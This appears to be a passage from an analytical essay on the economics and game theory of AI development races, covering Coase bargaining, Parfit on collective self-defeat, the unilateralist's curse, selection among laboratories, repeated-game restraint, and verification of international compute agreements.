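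Suppose that dumping the waste saves the firm 100 and costs the people downstream 150. If the firm has a right to dump, they can pay it 120 to stop, and both sides gain. If they have a right to clean water, the firm would have to pay them at least 150 for permission, which is more than dumping saves it. The dumping stops in both cases, and the law affects only who pays. Economists later called the general idea the Coase theorem. If the parties have clear rights and can bargain and enforce their agreements without cost, they will reach an efficient result, meaning that no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

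In the two-country example, a treaty to hold back would be worth 1 to each country. A country that broke the treaty while the other kept it would gain 0.6. A penalty above 0.6 would therefore deter a country that expected the other to comply, and one above 1.6 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other did. But if negotiating and policing the treaty reduced each country's payoff by more than 1, both would be right not to sign.

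Markets can sometimes reach an efficient result without any bargaining of this kind. According to the first welfare theorem, the modern version of the invisible hand, competitive markets do so when they cover everything people care about and nobody can influence prices. The proof starts from the assumption that some other arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person could not afford their new goods at market prices, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their present ones, or they could have bought something better with the money left over. The new arrangement would therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. The economy cannot supply goods worth that much, because firms already produce whatever is most profitable at those prices.

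Gauthier points out that people in such a market don't have to think about one another's strategies, because each faces fixed prices. Egoism works well there. He quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin, who called the prisoner's dilemma "the back of the Invisible Hand".

Enforceable contracts are the easiest condition to meet for a dangerous technology, at least between two firms in the same country. Even there, competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to develop a product more slowly. Between major powers, no court can force one to pay a penalty to another.

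Bargaining is easier if there are only a few developers, because they can at least meet. They may still fail to agree, because each knows better than the others how much it would lose by holding back and can exaggerate the loss to get better terms. A catastrophe would harm billions of people. They could in principle pay the developers to slow down, as the people downstream could pay the paper firm, but they would run into Olson's free-rider problem. Future generations cannot take part in the bargaining.

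The first welfare theorem assumes that all harm is priced, and of its conditions this one fails most clearly. As in Gan's model, a developer bears only part of the danger it adds, and others have no market in which to charge it for the rest. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect competition in dangerous technology to be efficient. A tax or liability could put a price on this harm, but someone would first have to estimate the risk.

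Coase knew that bargaining is often too expensive in practice, and he discussed firms and government regulation as other ways to deal with harm. His argument is most useful for finding out what went wrong. If rational developers reach a result that none of them wants, something must have prevented a deal, perhaps the lack of a court to enforce one or information that neither side would share. This is compatible with the original claim, because players in a prisoner's dilemma cannot make binding deals.

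### What is best for each and what is best for all

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked whether the prisoner's dilemma discredits the self-interest theory, the idea that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person is certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. The self-interest theory fits this definition in a prisoner's dilemma.

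Parfit imagines cooperators telling a self-interested group that cooperation has made them better off, even in self-interested terms. The others reply that each cooperator passed up something that would have been better for him, and is better off only because his companions cooperated too. Parfit thinks the cooperators are partly right, since together they do better for each of them. But the self-interest theory is about individual rationality and was never meant as a code for a group, so it does not fail in its own terms when a group does badly by following it. Self-interested people who had to choose a code to teach in schools would choose some version of morality. But someone who must act alone, and cannot affect what the others do, would still do better by defecting.

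This also limits what Gauthier can show. Parfit agrees that always being disposed to pursue one's own interest can be bad for a person, for instance if it drives others away. But the disposition causes that loss, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma each player loses because of how the other acts.

Self-interest is less at fault in a stag hunt. Two hunters who each go after a hare have successfully followed the self-interest theory, but so have two who hunt the stag together. Parfit calls a theory indeterminate in such coordination problems, because it fails to lead people towards the best outcome, though it does not lead them away from it.

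True dilemmas between two parties may also be rare. Parfit doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was one, because each side could see many of the weapons the other built and respond to them later. He thought the reasoning might be correct for secret research, where each side had to choose before it knew what the other had done.

Replacing self-interest with ordinary moral concern would not always help. In one of Parfit's examples, each of two parents can save either their own child from a harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. The same can happen to governments that put their own citizens first. It cannot happen to people who share a single aim, such as making the outcome best for everyone, because if their acts together produce the best outcome, each has done what the aim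 requires. Two laboratories that want the same future and agree on how to reach it are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, but two that each want their own values to shape the future could be.

Parfit held that a plausible moral theory must never be directly collectively self-defeating. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues that morality sometimes is. If so, developers who all acted as morality required could still produce a result that is worse by their own moral standards.

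## The view that error or selection, not rational choice, drives the outcome

Hofstadter, Gauthier and Coase all asked what rational people would do, but other writers explain an unwanted race without assuming that developers choose rationally. Some think developers race because they misjudge the prize, the danger or their rivals. Others think developers' beliefs hardly matter, because cautious organisations lose money, staff or territory until mainly those that behave like racers remain.

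### Talking a race into existence

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, gave an early warning that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it aimed to lead the world in AI. They assessed the risks of such talk as well as the risks of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

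Rhetoric can start a race only if developers' choices depend on what they expect of each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer races whatever it believes about its rival, so rhetoric about the rival doesn't affect its choice. In the stag hunt version of RAND's model, a country should hold back if it is more than about 53 per cent sure that its rival will. If two countries each put the chance at 60 per cent, both hold back and each gets a payoff of 6. If speeches about the other side's ambitions lower both estimates to 50 per cent, both race and each gets 3, even though their aims and the technology are the same as before. Each country then takes the other's racing as evidence that the speeches were right.

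Some of the people who spread the belief in an AI race with China gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the technology industry promoting the belief in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that OpenAI has used the race as an argument against rules on copyrighted material. These motives don't make the belief false, but an official who hears the same warning from five companies that would all benefit from looser rules should not count it as five independent opinions.

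### Doubts about the prize and the danger

Advocates of racing usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these advocates overrate this advantage and underrate the danger of pursuing it.

Advocates tend to treat the danger as a technical problem of making AI act as its developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other routes to a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Whoever controls the AI could misuse it. A rival could start a war to prevent its completion. A series of smaller disruptions could end in collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to machines. Solving the technical problem would not by itself prevent any of these. If each of the five routes had an independent 5 per cent chance of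 leading to catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23 per cent, and a government that considered only the technical problem would account for less than a quarter of it.

Racing also weakens the research that is supposed to make racing safe. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer who feels unable to stop. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one arrives.

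Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough to win the prize. A country might need to be at capability level 30, say, while its rivals were at 15. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. In 2025, people generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. A state that still fell behind could attack the leader's data centres, as Katzke and Futerman also warn. An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead quickly, but if the leader then lost control of its AI, no human would hold the advantage.

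The history of other technologies partly supports these doubts. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and find that these affect military power broadly but slowly, because much of the effect comes through the wider economy. This counts against sudden domination, but a lead can still have value, since they also find that such a technology can strengthen a military that already leads if its country has the stronger industry. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands, which would reduce what a country gains by being first.

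Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their doubts about the prize are not conclusive, and they use payoffs to show how those doubts could affect the choice. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it is left behind. They then lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of the danger, and for racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful.

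| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If B holds back, A's two options are equally good, and if B races, A still does better by racing. A country with the slightest doubt about its rival should therefore race. The payoff from racing alone would have to fall a little further to change this. If it were 2, the game would be a stag hunt, and a country should hold back when it was more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would too.

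Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose a rival is 90 per cent likely to race against a country that races. With the payoffs in the table, racing then brings an average of 1.2, and holding back brings more if it lowers the chance of the rival racing below 60 per cent. They think holding back would make a rival substantially less likely to race. In July 2025, they did not believe a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many of the best models for anyone to download. A country that started racing in those conditions might have prompted another to race against it.

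### The unilateralist's curse

Mistakes can do harm even when nobody is competing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group of agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take an action that affects all the others. They showed that if each agent relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best.

Suppose twenty laboratories have each developed a similar model and are deciding whether to let anyone download it. Releasing it would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all twenty judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 64 per cent. With five laboratories it would be 23 per cent, and with fifty it would be 92 per cent. These figures would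 be lower if the laboratories' errors were linked. If all twenty relied on the same safety test, and it was wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance of any release would be only 5 per cent, though all twenty would then release the model.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a related problem, the winner's curse. The person who wins an auction may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Something similar can happen in a race. Suppose five governments estimate the value of being first, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 150% of the true value. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about a third too high. In Polborn's model, where the least cautious player sets the risk for everybody, the most optimistic government could determine how dangerous the race became.

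A laboratory can protect itself against the curse by asking why nobody else has acted. If a release is as likely to be good as bad before anyone studies it, and each laboratory judges correctly 95 per cent of the time, a laboratory that concludes the release is good can be 95 per cent confident. Its confidence should fall to 50 per cent if it learns that another laboratory independently studied the question and decided against release, and to 5 per cent after a second refusal. In this simple case, the curse affects only laboratories that fail to take the others' restraint into account. In practice, a laboratory may not know whether the others decided against release or are still working on their own models.

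To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. Group members could, for example, share their reasons or vote on the decision. If a release needed the support of at least three of the twenty laboratories, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 64 per cent to just under 8 per cent.

A rule that lets any laboratory veto a release can also block good ones. If a release is a good idea and each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of thinking otherwise, the rule will block it 64 per cent of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit the historical record does not clearly support their principle, since people who defied a consensus have often turned out to be right. This is a good objection to conformity as a general rule, but a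 weaker one when an action is irreversible and could kill people who had no say in it.

### Selection among organisations

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed how a market can produce predictable results even if nobody in it plans ahead. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving later, although none of them chose the road for its petrol.

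To apply the idea to AI, suppose there are many laboratories, and the cautious ones do 90 per cent of the work. Cautious laboratories grow by 20 per cent a year, and those that cut corners grow by 50 per cent. The corner-cutters would do just over half of the work after ten years and about 91 per cent after twenty, even if no laboratory changed its policy and no director ever thought about a race.

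Accidents can reverse the corner-cutters' advantage, but only if they fall on the laboratories that cause them. If each corner-cutting laboratory had a 20 per cent chance every year of ruining itself, its group would on average grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, the same as the cautious group. At any higher risk, the cautious laboratories would gain ground. Selection does not work against corner-cutting when the risk is a shared catastrophe, because the catastrophe would destroy both groups alike and the corner-cutters grow faster until it happens.

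The political scientist Allan Dafoe extends this kind of argument to states, in a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism. Economic and military competition limits how long a society can do without a powerful technology, since societies that refuse it tend to lose wealth or territory to those that adopt it. Vinge reached a similar conclusion about bans, but in his account governments understand their situation, whereas selection would work even if they didn't. Dafoe also thinks that technology can seem to follow a fixed path when observed over centuries and across many societies, but that close study of any one decision shows people arguing over real alternatives.

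Selection is probably a weaker force in AI than these examples suggest. It works best on large populations over many generations, but there are only a few leading laboratories, and states seldom disappear. In such a small group, luck can matter more than a steady advantage. Alchian illustrates the role of luck with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and the leader in each would be ahead only by luck. A laboratory that cut corners and took the lead may also have been lucky.

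Laboratories may also start racing because they copy others. Alchian expected firms that cannot work out the best course to imitate whatever successful firms have in common. He noted that people who break the rules are called innovators if they succeed and reckless if they fail. Imitation doesn't require any laboratory to close, so it could spread racing through a small group much faster than selection could.

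Outside money can also keep selection from working. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* discusses American manufacturers who automated their machine tools after the Second World War. Their engineers distrusted hourly workers, and one said in a 1960s survey that he would mechanise even if labour were slightly cheaper. MacKenzie thinks that firms could arguably afford such preferences only because military funding protected them. Japanese competitors, who cared less about controlling their workers, later overtook many of the American firms. A government could protect cautious laboratories in the same way to keep them in business.

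### Progress that people expect

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie criticizes the idea that technology follows a path of its own. In *Inventing Accuracy*, his history of missile guidance, he argues that increasingly accurate missiles were not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. In *Response 9*, a student paper on the book, Downes quotes a passage in which MacKenzie says the people doing this work thought less about Armageddon or the Russians than about getting the job done, negotiating the next contract and keeping others off their turf.

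MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* explains how a trend can last without any force of its own. Between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, experts broadly agreed on how quickly supercomputers would improve (for example, a tenfold increase in speed every five years). Designers used these estimates to decide how fast their next machine had to be to compete. The designer of the ETA10 decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5. The forecast came true partly because designers worked to meet it. It also kept them from aiming higher, since a still faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail. According to a review in Books & Culture, MacKenzie found that the laser gyroscope also became the standard in aircraft navigation largely through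 a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The supercomputer designers each correctly expected their rivals to aim for a tenfold improvement. A slower pace might have suited them all just as well if they had all expected it, so the trend looks like one of several possible equilibria. AI developers who plan their next model around what they expect from their rivals may also be keeping up a pace that none of them needs.

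MacKenzie's and Dafoe's explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when one laboratory slows down. If expectations sustain the race, rivals who see it slow down may lower their own targets, whereas if selection sustains the race, they will take its customers and staff. Both explanations could be true at once. A designer who aimed for a fivefold improvement while everyone else aimed for tenfold would presumably have lost sales, but if all the designers had lowered their targets together, none would have fallen behind.

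### Can a mistaken race still be rational?

A defender of the rational-choice account can accept much of this. If two countries in a stag hunt persuade each other to race, both choose rationally, because each choice fits the country's beliefs about its rival, even if their fears were initially false.

Mistakes about the technology are harder to reconcile with the claim that rational choices can lead to unwanted outcomes. A government that races for a benefit the technology can't deliver may fail to serve its own aims, whatever it believes about its rival. Many economists would still call its choice rational if its belief was reasonable given the evidence it had. The original claim then holds in a weaker form, that rational people with poor information can bring about a result none of them wants. This applies only to reasonable beliefs, because if unreasonable ones counted too, almost any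 disaster could count as a product of rational choice.

Alchian doubted that evidence can always identify the best choice. When each option has several possible outcomes, a firm cannot just pick the most profitable one, because one option may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of ruin. Decision theorists would reply that payoffs should already reflect the chooser's attitude to risk. That works when the payoffs are known, but developers have to guess both the chance of a catastrophe and the value of being first.

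Selection can also lead back to rational choice, because a director who watches cautious laboratories fail has a good reason to become less cautious. The boards in Critch's story do this when they give up oversight to keep their companies fast. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) explains that economists can model the firms that survive as if they were rational, even though real firms cannot maximise profit. A race produced by selection can therefore look the same as one that rational developers chose.

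The race would develop differently under each explanation. Developers who understood the situation best would race as readily as the others in a prisoner's dilemma, but less readily if racing were based on an error. If it were an error, good evidence that the prize was small would also slow everybody down. Under the unilateralist's curse, we would expect the first laboratory to release a dangerous model to be unusually optimistic and most of the others to have refused, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma any of them would have released it.

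If selection were at work, a change in conditions would alter which organisations grew, even if none of them changed its behaviour. Alchian gives the example of businessmen who all say that higher wages don't affect how many people they employ. They may be telling the truth, but firms that already use less labour will have lower costs and tend to survive, so the industry as a whole will use less labour. Similarly, the heads of AI laboratories could sincerely want to slow down while the industry sped up.

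Better information would help most against mistakes about the prize, and laboratories that shared their judgements could avoid many of the releases that the unilateralist's curse would otherwise produce. Developers who see that they are in a prisoner's dilemma need a different remedy, such as a large enough tax on racing. The tax could also work against selection, even if directors ignored it. In the example of the two groups of laboratories, any cost that cut the corner-cutters' growth from 50 per cent to below 20 per cent a year would let the cautious ones grow faster than them. The tax would be less effective against the unilateralist's curse, because someone who believes that a release will save lives may be willing to pay it.

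If selection drives the outcome, persuading individual directors would achieve little, because a laboratory that heeded the warning would shrink and others would replace it. A government would have to change what a laboratory needs to survive, for instance by closing those that fail a safety inspection or funding those that fall behind because they took care.

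## Whether rivals can observe and answer each other's moves

Parfit doubted that the US-Soviet arms race was a true prisoner's dilemma, because each side could see many of the other's weapons and respond to them. In most models that predict an AI race, developers choose once, without seeing what the others choose, so a developer who races never faces a response. Real developers revise their plans every few months and know something about what their rivals are doing. Before speeding up, they have reason to consider how soon a rival would notice and how it would respond.

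### Restraint in a repeated game

In the two-country example built on RAND's model, joint restraint is worth 6 to each country, a joint race 5, and racing alone 6.6. Suppose the countries make this choice and receive the payoffs every year. Each holds back until the other races, then races for ever, a strategy called a grim trigger. A country that breaks the agreement gains 0.6 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year's payoff at a fraction δ of the previous year's, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ). This total exceeds 0.6 when δ is above 0.375, so even a country that values next year's payoff only half as much as this year's would keep the agreement.

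The folk theorem generalises this result. If players meet repeatedly with no known end, and care enough about the future, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to. The theorem resembles Tennenholtz's result about programs that read each other, except that players rely on the threat of later punishment. The folk theorem shows only that restraint is possible, because racing every year is also an equilibrium. It also fails for the prisoner's dilemma if everyone knows which round will be the last. Both players would race in that round, so neither would have anything to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

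### When winning ends the game

The race to develop AGI can be won only once, and rivals may then be unable to punish the winner. Abraham and colleagues therefore built a second version of their model, in which two countries choose in every round whether to race or hold back. With probability p, neither country develops AGI in that round and they choose again. Otherwise one country develops it, and the game ends with the payoffs given above.

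This calculation ignores, for now, anything the countries earn before AGI arrives. A country that breaks an agreement to hold back can expect a payoff of 6.6 if AGI arrives in the same round. If AGI arrives later, the country can expect only 5, because its rival will have started racing too. On average, cheating is worth 5 + 1.6(1 − p), where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, compared with 6 for keeping the agreement. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round, cheating is worth 5.32 and both countries can hold back. If the chance is 70 per cent, cheating is worth 6.12 and the agreement fails.

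This assumes that the rival notices cheating after one round. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, cheating is worth 5 + 1.6(1 − pᵏ). With a 20 per cent chance of arrival per round, the agreement holds with a delay of four rounds but not five.

Ordinary AI also earns money while the countries wait. Let C be what each earns per round if both hold back, D what each earns if both race, and F what a country earns by racing alone. With the symbols of the earlier model, where A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is the chance that a country holding back alone still comes first, and c is the shared harm from racing, a grim trigger keeps both countries from racing if

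c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

When AGI is unlikely in any one round, p/(1 − p) is large and the difference between C and D matters most. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings greater benefits than a joint race in the meantime.

If racing brings a higher payoff before AGI arrives, a long wait makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose racing adds 0.1 to a country's payoff each round, whatever the other country does. The agreement still holds when the chance of AGI is 20 per cent per round, but it fails at 10 per cent, even though both countries would still slightly prefer joint restraint. A laboratory that earns more by releasing models faster may be in this position.

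In this model, racing affects who develops AGI first but not when AGI arrives. If racing also made AGI arrive sooner, a side that cheated would be more likely to win before its rival could respond. Tan's model of preemption describes the extreme case, in which the first deployment decides the outcome and the rival has no time to respond.

### Racing past a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh give the fullest account of what firms do when they can observe and respond to each other's moves. In their model of a race, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Once either firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits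 occurs at a rate λ.

Firm i's profit at any moment is exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms discount future profits at rate r. They are pacing if both develop at speed g and stay exactly at the threshold, and racing if both develop at speed 1.

Suppose they start level at the threshold and that λ is constant above it. For each unit of initial annual profit, the two courses are worth

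pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Let g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and r = 0.15, with time in years. Pacing is then worth 10 and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ), so the firms do at least as well by pacing together only if λ is 0.05 or more.

| Disaster rate per year | Both pace | Both race | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing |
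| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between the three regions are at 0.05 and 0.15. A firm that slows from speed 1 to speed 0.5 gives up half a unit of capability a year. If its rival slows too, the firm's annual profit growth falls by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 0.05, and pacing is worthwhile if it removes a danger larger than 0.05. If the firm slows alone, its profit growth falls by 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. If the danger exceeds 0.15, a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. A firm that is level or behind cannot remove the danger by slowing alone, because its rival would still pass the threshold.

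When the annual rate of disaster is below 0.05, the firms are in deadlock, and by racing each can guarantee itself at least the payoff it gets when both race, whatever its rival does. At a rate of 0.03, they accept a 26 per cent chance of disaster within ten years in return for faster growth.

Society can badly need a slower pace even when the danger is low and neither firm wants to slow down. At a disaster rate of 0.03 a year, racing instead of pacing gains the two firms 5 between them, measured in units of one firm's initial annual profit. If outsiders lose H in a disaster, their expected loss, discounted at the same 0.15 a year as profits, is H × 0.03/(0.03 + 0.15), or H/6. Outsiders therefore lose more from the race than the firms gain if H is above 30, leaving aside what customers gain from faster progress. The losses from a global catastrophe would be far above that level.

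At disaster rates between 0.05 and 0.15, both firms prefer to pace, and each can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for disaster rates up to the upper boundary, this threat can keep both firms pacing permanently if and only if both prefer pacing to a joint race at every stage. The result is this strong because each firm sees the other's speed immediately, so a firm that speeds up gets no head start.

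Firms that cooperate may also agree to take risks. Over almost all of this middle range in the example, there is an equilibrium in which one firm develops dangerously for a while and the other gets its turn later, and both firms prefer it to pacing. Being able to watch each other helps them keep this bargain too.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Laboratories usually have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by keeping a firm's capability hidden for a fixed time, L, until the firm deploys it. A firm that starts to race can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival can then race as well, but it can't undo the lead.

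With the numbers above, pacing cannot last if the disaster rate is below 0.05, even with no delay. At 0.06 it can last only if the delay L is at most about one year, and at 0.10 the limit is about 5.8 years. At 0.15 or above, it can last with any delay.

A six-month delay would therefore matter little in this example, since it raises the lowest rate at which pacing can last only from 0.05 to about 0.055. It would matter more if AI sped up research, because a cheat could get further ahead in the same six months. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. If a model could cause a disaster before deployment, their calculation would understate the danger of a hidden race.

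One suggestion is that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, follow their unreleased models. According to The Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, continuing access for an independent evaluator is only a proposal in the United States. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory during development.

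Faster detection can also do harm if the firms barely trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm fears that its rival is the type that never stops. In the paper's numerical example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. Here that unit is taken to be a year, and each firm is assumed to see only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop.

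| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| 1 year | Both race until disaster |
| 6 months | A certain race to disaster is no longer an equilibrium |

If a firm needs three years to detect that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is so dangerous that each firm may prefer to stop without it. If detection takes one year, each would rather wait for proof, but neither is willing to stop first, so both keep racing. If it takes six months, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does better by stopping first, because a rational rival would notice and follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore remove the only equilibrium in which both firms stop, and a larger one could make restraint possible again.

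### Knowing how strong a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that telling teams more about each other's capabilities could make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to Armstrong's model. The state with more capability left after giving some up for safety is more likely, but not certain, to win, and its chance of winning rises with a number m, which they call decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 60 per cent of the time when m is 2, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

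Publishing both states' capabilities makes them compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. The states are at least as safe when neither knows even its own capability as when each knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the goal gets closer. Openness would then reduce the danger at first but might increase it near the end. This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency, but the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once, so they can use what they learn to decide how much safety to give up, but not to respond if a rival speeds up.

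An agreement depends more on knowing whether rivals are complying than on knowing how advanced they are. If an inspector could confirm that a laboratory was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how advanced its models were, rivals could respond to cheating without learning how close the race was. This would be difficult if the agreement limited capability itself, but easier if it limited the computing power each laboratory could use.

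### More than two rivals

Restraint can still be possible when there are more firms. *Racing to Ruin* considers rational firms that immediately see each other stop, and extends its result for them to any number of firms. Once the technology is dangerous enough, the last firm still developing it would rather stop. The second-to-last can therefore stop knowing that the last will follow, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first.

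The argument fails if even one firm might never stop. If each of five rivals has an independent 10 per cent chance of being such a firm, the chance that there is at least one is 41 per cent. False alarms also become more common as the number of members in an agreement grows. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance every year of appearing to cheat when it hasn't. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18 per cent with two members and 64 per cent with ten. Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm would start a permanent race among all the members, so a large group would need milder penalties and time to check accusations.

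*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that a leader and a laggard in a technology race can sometimes keep without outside enforcement. The laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard then has something to lose by cheating, even if it could never catch up by racing.

### Checking an agreement

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of checking compliance. The rules might limit the computing power anyone can use without inspection. Inspectors would then have to track the specialised chips developers use to train large models. The paper leaves open whether people could use consumer chips to get around the limit.

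Researchers have made progress on the technical part. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a detector that uses a meter outside the chips to measure their power draw. Training on many chips at once produces a regular rhythm, which the detector can find even when the operator says the chips are only running finished models. When operators tried to disguise the rhythm in long training runs, the detector caught most of those runs within a day. The only disguise that weakened it was varying the amount of real work in each step.

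*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a group of machines and the outside world. The recording would be evidence of what the machines were doing, without requiring both sides to trust the processors inside.

In the examples above, pacing could survive delays much longer than a day. But a power meter works only where it is installed, so it would not reveal a secret data centre. Nor would it reveal a better algorithm that made the same chips more productive. The chance that inspectors miss a site altogether may matter more to an agreement than how quickly they can catch cheating at known sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges checks built into the hardware to be feasible in principle but unevenly developed.

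Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of shared risks on which the two countries can cooperate. So far, the two governments have agreed to the more modest step of setting up a direct channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Such a channel can prevent misunderstandings, but it depends on each government to report what happens on its own side.

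Detection deters violations only if it leads to a response that the other side fears. Racing is one such response, but it endangers the country that uses it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade instead, and argues that China would reject any deal that left it permanently in second place. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed in 2026, has no comparable penalty. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the accord does not legally require the companies to change what they do.

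### Measurements that would settle the point

Restraint depends first on whether rivals can detect cheating before a head start becomes decisive. Governments could estimate how long detection takes by testing inspectors against teams that try to hide training runs, including at sites the inspectors don't know about. It is harder to estimate how soon a lead becomes decisive, but the time rivals take to match a new AI model's abilities offers some indication. A game in which each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, would be a poor guide to AI if rivals usually caught up within a few months and cheating was detected within weeks, but it would be close to accurate if a hidden project could win before anyone noticed it.

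Whether firms can get stuck in an unwanted race also depends on how much a rival's progress reduces their profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a constant disaster rate, the range of danger in which this can happen has a width of (1 − g)β, which is 0.1 in the example. The range would almost disappear if a rival's progress hardly reduced a laboratory's profits. Economists could estimate α and β by comparing laboratories' revenues before and after their own releases and their rivals'. The same data would show whether careful development is as profitable as racing while everyone waits for AGI. In RAND's model, this determines whether a long wait helps restraint.

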